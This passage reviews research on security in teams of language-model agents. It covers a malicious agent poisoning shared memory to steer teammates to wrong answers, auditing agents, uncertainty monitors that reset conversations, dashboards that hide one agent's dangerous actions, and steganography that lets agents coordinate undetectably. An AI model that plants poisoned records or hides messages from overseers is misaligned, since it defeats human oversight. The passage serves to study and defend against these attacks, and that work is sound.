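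They also compared two kinds of memory. The basic memory stored complete records of successful tasks and gave the agents the three most similar to the new question. G-Memory, an existing system that organises past tasks and general lessons in a hierarchy, gave the agents one successful record and three lessons.

The table gives the results for gpt-5.4-nano. Attack success is the share of questions that the team normally answered correctly but now answered with the attacker's chosen wrong answer:

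| Memory and questions | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Success with the claim made only in the debate | Success with the poisoned record alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 83% | 52% | 32.5% | 3.6% | 22.9% |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 83% | 16% | 79.5% | 18.1% | 60.2% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 67% | 12% | 79.1% | 11.9% | 49.3% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 81% | 63% | 22.2% | 2.5% | 9.9% |
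| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 79% | 49% | 34.2% | 25.3% | 13.9% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 76% | 41% | 39.5% | 10.5% | 18.4% |

In the full attack, the malicious agent also joined the final debate and urged its teammates to apply the stored claim. The last column shows results with an honest agent in its place, and the poisoned record still misled the team on many questions. With the basic memory, the record did far more harm than the same claim made directly in the debate. The exception was TruthfulQA with G-Memory, where the direct claim did more harm, partly because the system retrieved a poisoned record only about half the time.

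Ahn and Chang argue that the claim is more credible because it is part of a past success. Measurements on Gemma4-31B support this. A poisoned record led honest agents to give the attacker's answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before they had read anything from their teammates. This rose to 0.86 in the second round, when the malicious agent urged them to apply the claim. When the malicious agent made the claim without a stored record, the probability was only 0.03. In one medical example with gpt-5.4-nano, an honest agent recognised the evidence for the right answer but followed the stored guidance anyway.

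Part of the malicious agent's added effect comes from the majority vote. The agent casts one of the three votes itself, so it needs to convince only one of its two teammates. When the attack uses only the poisoned record, all three agents are honest, and two of them have to choose the wrong answer.

The small memory also favoured the attacker. If all ten earlier tasks are in the memory and three of them contain the claim, a random pick of three records includes at least one poisoned record 71% of the time, and a random pick of one record is poisoned 30% of the time. The actual rates were 87% to 100% for the basic memory and 51% to 58% for G-Memory. In a memory with thousands of honest records, a poisoned one would compete with many more records for retrieval. An attacker might also not know future questions.

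*SoK* (2026), a review of security research on teams of language-model agents, describes 15 evaluations that test attacks on teams without showing whether a single agent would fail in the same way. Ahn and Chang's main comparisons have the same weakness. They isolate the effect of the memory well, but all of them use three agents, so they don't show whether debate protects agents from a poisoned record or makes the harm worse.

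### Auditing the records

Ahn and Chang also had an auditing agent read the discussions afterwards and flag suspicious behaviour. They counted an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged neither the target task nor any of the three tasks chosen for planting the claim. With the basic memory, attack success fell from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. With G-Memory, the rates after auditing were 7.4%, 17.7% and 27.6%.

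This way of counting favors the auditor, because an alarm on the target task comes after the team has given the wrong answer. To prevent the harm, the auditor would have to flag the earlier record and the team would have to remove it before the target question arrived.

The auditor helped least with medical questions, where specialised claims are hard to check from the discussion alone. On reasoning questions, a false claim is more likely to contradict a calculation the agents can do themselves. Ahn and Chang recommend checking individual contributions before storing them, because agents can reach a correct final answer even when some of what they wrote along the way is wrong.

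### A monitor that looks for uncertainty

An earlier kind of monitor runs while the agents work. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) use an agent's uncertainty to predict whether its team will fail. The monitor measures this uncertainty from the probabilities that the language model assigns to possible next tokens when the agent names a suspect in a detective game or an amount to take from a shared resource.

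One measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. If an agent gives one suspect a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. The monitor can combine the highest entropy with two other measures of the distribution's shape and the number of turns so far. A simple classifier, trained on earlier games, uses these numbers to estimate the probability of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system resets the communication and lets the agents try again.

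In the main detective game, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what all ten suspects look like. Allowing one reset raised the success rate by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. In a version where all agents have the same role, the gains were between 4.1 and 7.0 points. The largest gain in the detective games was 17.4 points, for Llama with 14 suspects and two resets.

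A second chance alone doesn't explain these gains. Qwen's success rate in the main game was 59.8% without resets, 70.1% with the best monitor and one reset, and 62.0% with the monitor that had done worst in validation. Resetting only the agent that triggered the alarm, not the conversation, gave 56.6%. However, with one reset, the average game grew from about 24 turns to 32.

The results were less certain in a fishing game, where agents share a fish stock that recovers between rounds. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the stock survived in 7 of 20 test games (35%) without the monitor and 11 of 20 (55%) with it, but the 95% uncertainty ranges overlap widely. With GPT-4o, the stock survived every game even without the monitor, and the agents used the fish somewhat more efficiently with it.

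Barbi and colleagues call an agent rogue if it causes the team to fail, but their experiments included only ordinary errors, with no deliberate attackers. They reviewed 50 alarms and found that 48% involved information an agent had made up, 16% an agent that kept asking about the same suspect, 8% an agent that lost track of its role and 4% an agent that failed to recall something it had been told. They found no clear problem in the other 24%.

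A deliberate attacker may be harder to catch this way, because it can state a falsehood confidently. A poisoned memory can also make honest agents confident in the wrong answer. Resetting the conversation wouldn't remove that memory, so the team would probably retrieve it again on its next attempt.

### Averages that hide one agent

Someone who oversees a large team of agents may see only a summary of its activity. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that dashboards can hide one agent's dangerous action among routine ones by giving all actions equal prominence. They also describe how a dangerous sequence can be missed when each agent's steps look harmless on their own and no screen shows them together.

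As with reward records, pooling anomaly scores across agents makes a change in one agent harder to detect but a change in all of them easier to detect. For example, if ten agents have independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 4 in one agent's score raises the team average by 1.3 standard errors, while a rise of 1 in every score raises it by 3.2.

The warning about averages is therefore sound, but it doesn't show how often real monitoring systems miss attacks for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues drew up their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert check it. The list is useful for finding possible weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how common or harmful they are.

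### Messages that leave no evidence

Perfectly secure steganography, which hides a message in ordinary text, provides the clearest support for the warning by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues about hidden coordination. A language model often has several equally natural ways to continue a sentence. Two agents with a secret key can use these choices to encode information while keeping the probability of every possible text exactly what it would be without a hidden message. The information rate for detection is then zero, as in a perfect illusory attack, so collecting more messages doesn't make the hidden communication easier to detect.

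This argument is mathematically strong but has limits. It assumes that the agents can carry out the scheme and share a key, although Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite newer methods that let agents establish a key covertly. It also applies only when overseers do nothing but read the messages. Rewording every message before delivery could destroy the hidden code, but it might also change the message's ordinary meaning. If the agents use hidden messages to coordinate harmful actions, those actions may leave evidence even though the text doesn't. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the effects of covert communication and limiting the harm from undetected attacks.

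The false sums and planted claims in the experiments are a different kind of problem because they appear in plain text. Checks miss them when only the final answer is examined or when the checker lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

### Whether similar agents judge independently

Having several agents check one another helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents wrongly accepts a false claim 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts the claim 10.4% of the time. If all three always make the same decision, the majority accepts it 20% of the time, no better than a single agent. If they share a single decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, the majority accepts it 15.2% of the time.

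The same applies to averages. If n agents' scores have a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. The shift that raised the team average by 3.2 standard errors would then raise it by only 1.3.

Ahn and Chang's agents ran on the same model and read the same poisoned records, and either could lead them to make the same mistakes. The records act like corruption at the source of a reward, which affects every agent's evidence at once. But the study doesn't measure how correlated the agents' mistakes were, because it reports the team's answers and the agents' average confidence, not how often particular agents were wrong together.

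Researchers could measure the correlation between agents' mistakes by giving each agent the same false claims separately and counting how often they are wrong together. If two agents are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong 9% of the time. If both were wrong 24% of the time, the correlation would be (0.24 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.71. Repeating the test with different models, and with and without the shared memory, would show how much of the correlation comes from using the same model and how much comes from the shared memory.

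Error rates for individual judges aren't enough to predict how well the judges work together. Blagoev and colleagues' judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 3.8% of the completions containing the fixed phrase, while their judge with 32 billion accepted 37%, so models from the same family can differ considerably. If a completion had to pass both judges and their mistakes were independent, about 1.4% would get through. But if the larger judge also accepted every completion that the smaller one wrongly accepted, the rate would still be 3.8%, and adding the larger judge would bring no improvement.

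Models that judge text while learning from it can also all fail for the same reason. In another experiment, Blagoev and colleagues had the models in training act as their own judges. The models eventually accepted every completion, because training rewarded them for good answers but never for spotting poisoned ones.

Using different models would reduce the mistakes that come from shared training, but the agents could still all rely on the same poisoned record. A team could have one agent answer without access to the shared memory and investigate whenever its answer differs from the others'. This agent couldn't draw on past experience, so its answer would be a useful check only on questions it can work out without the memory.
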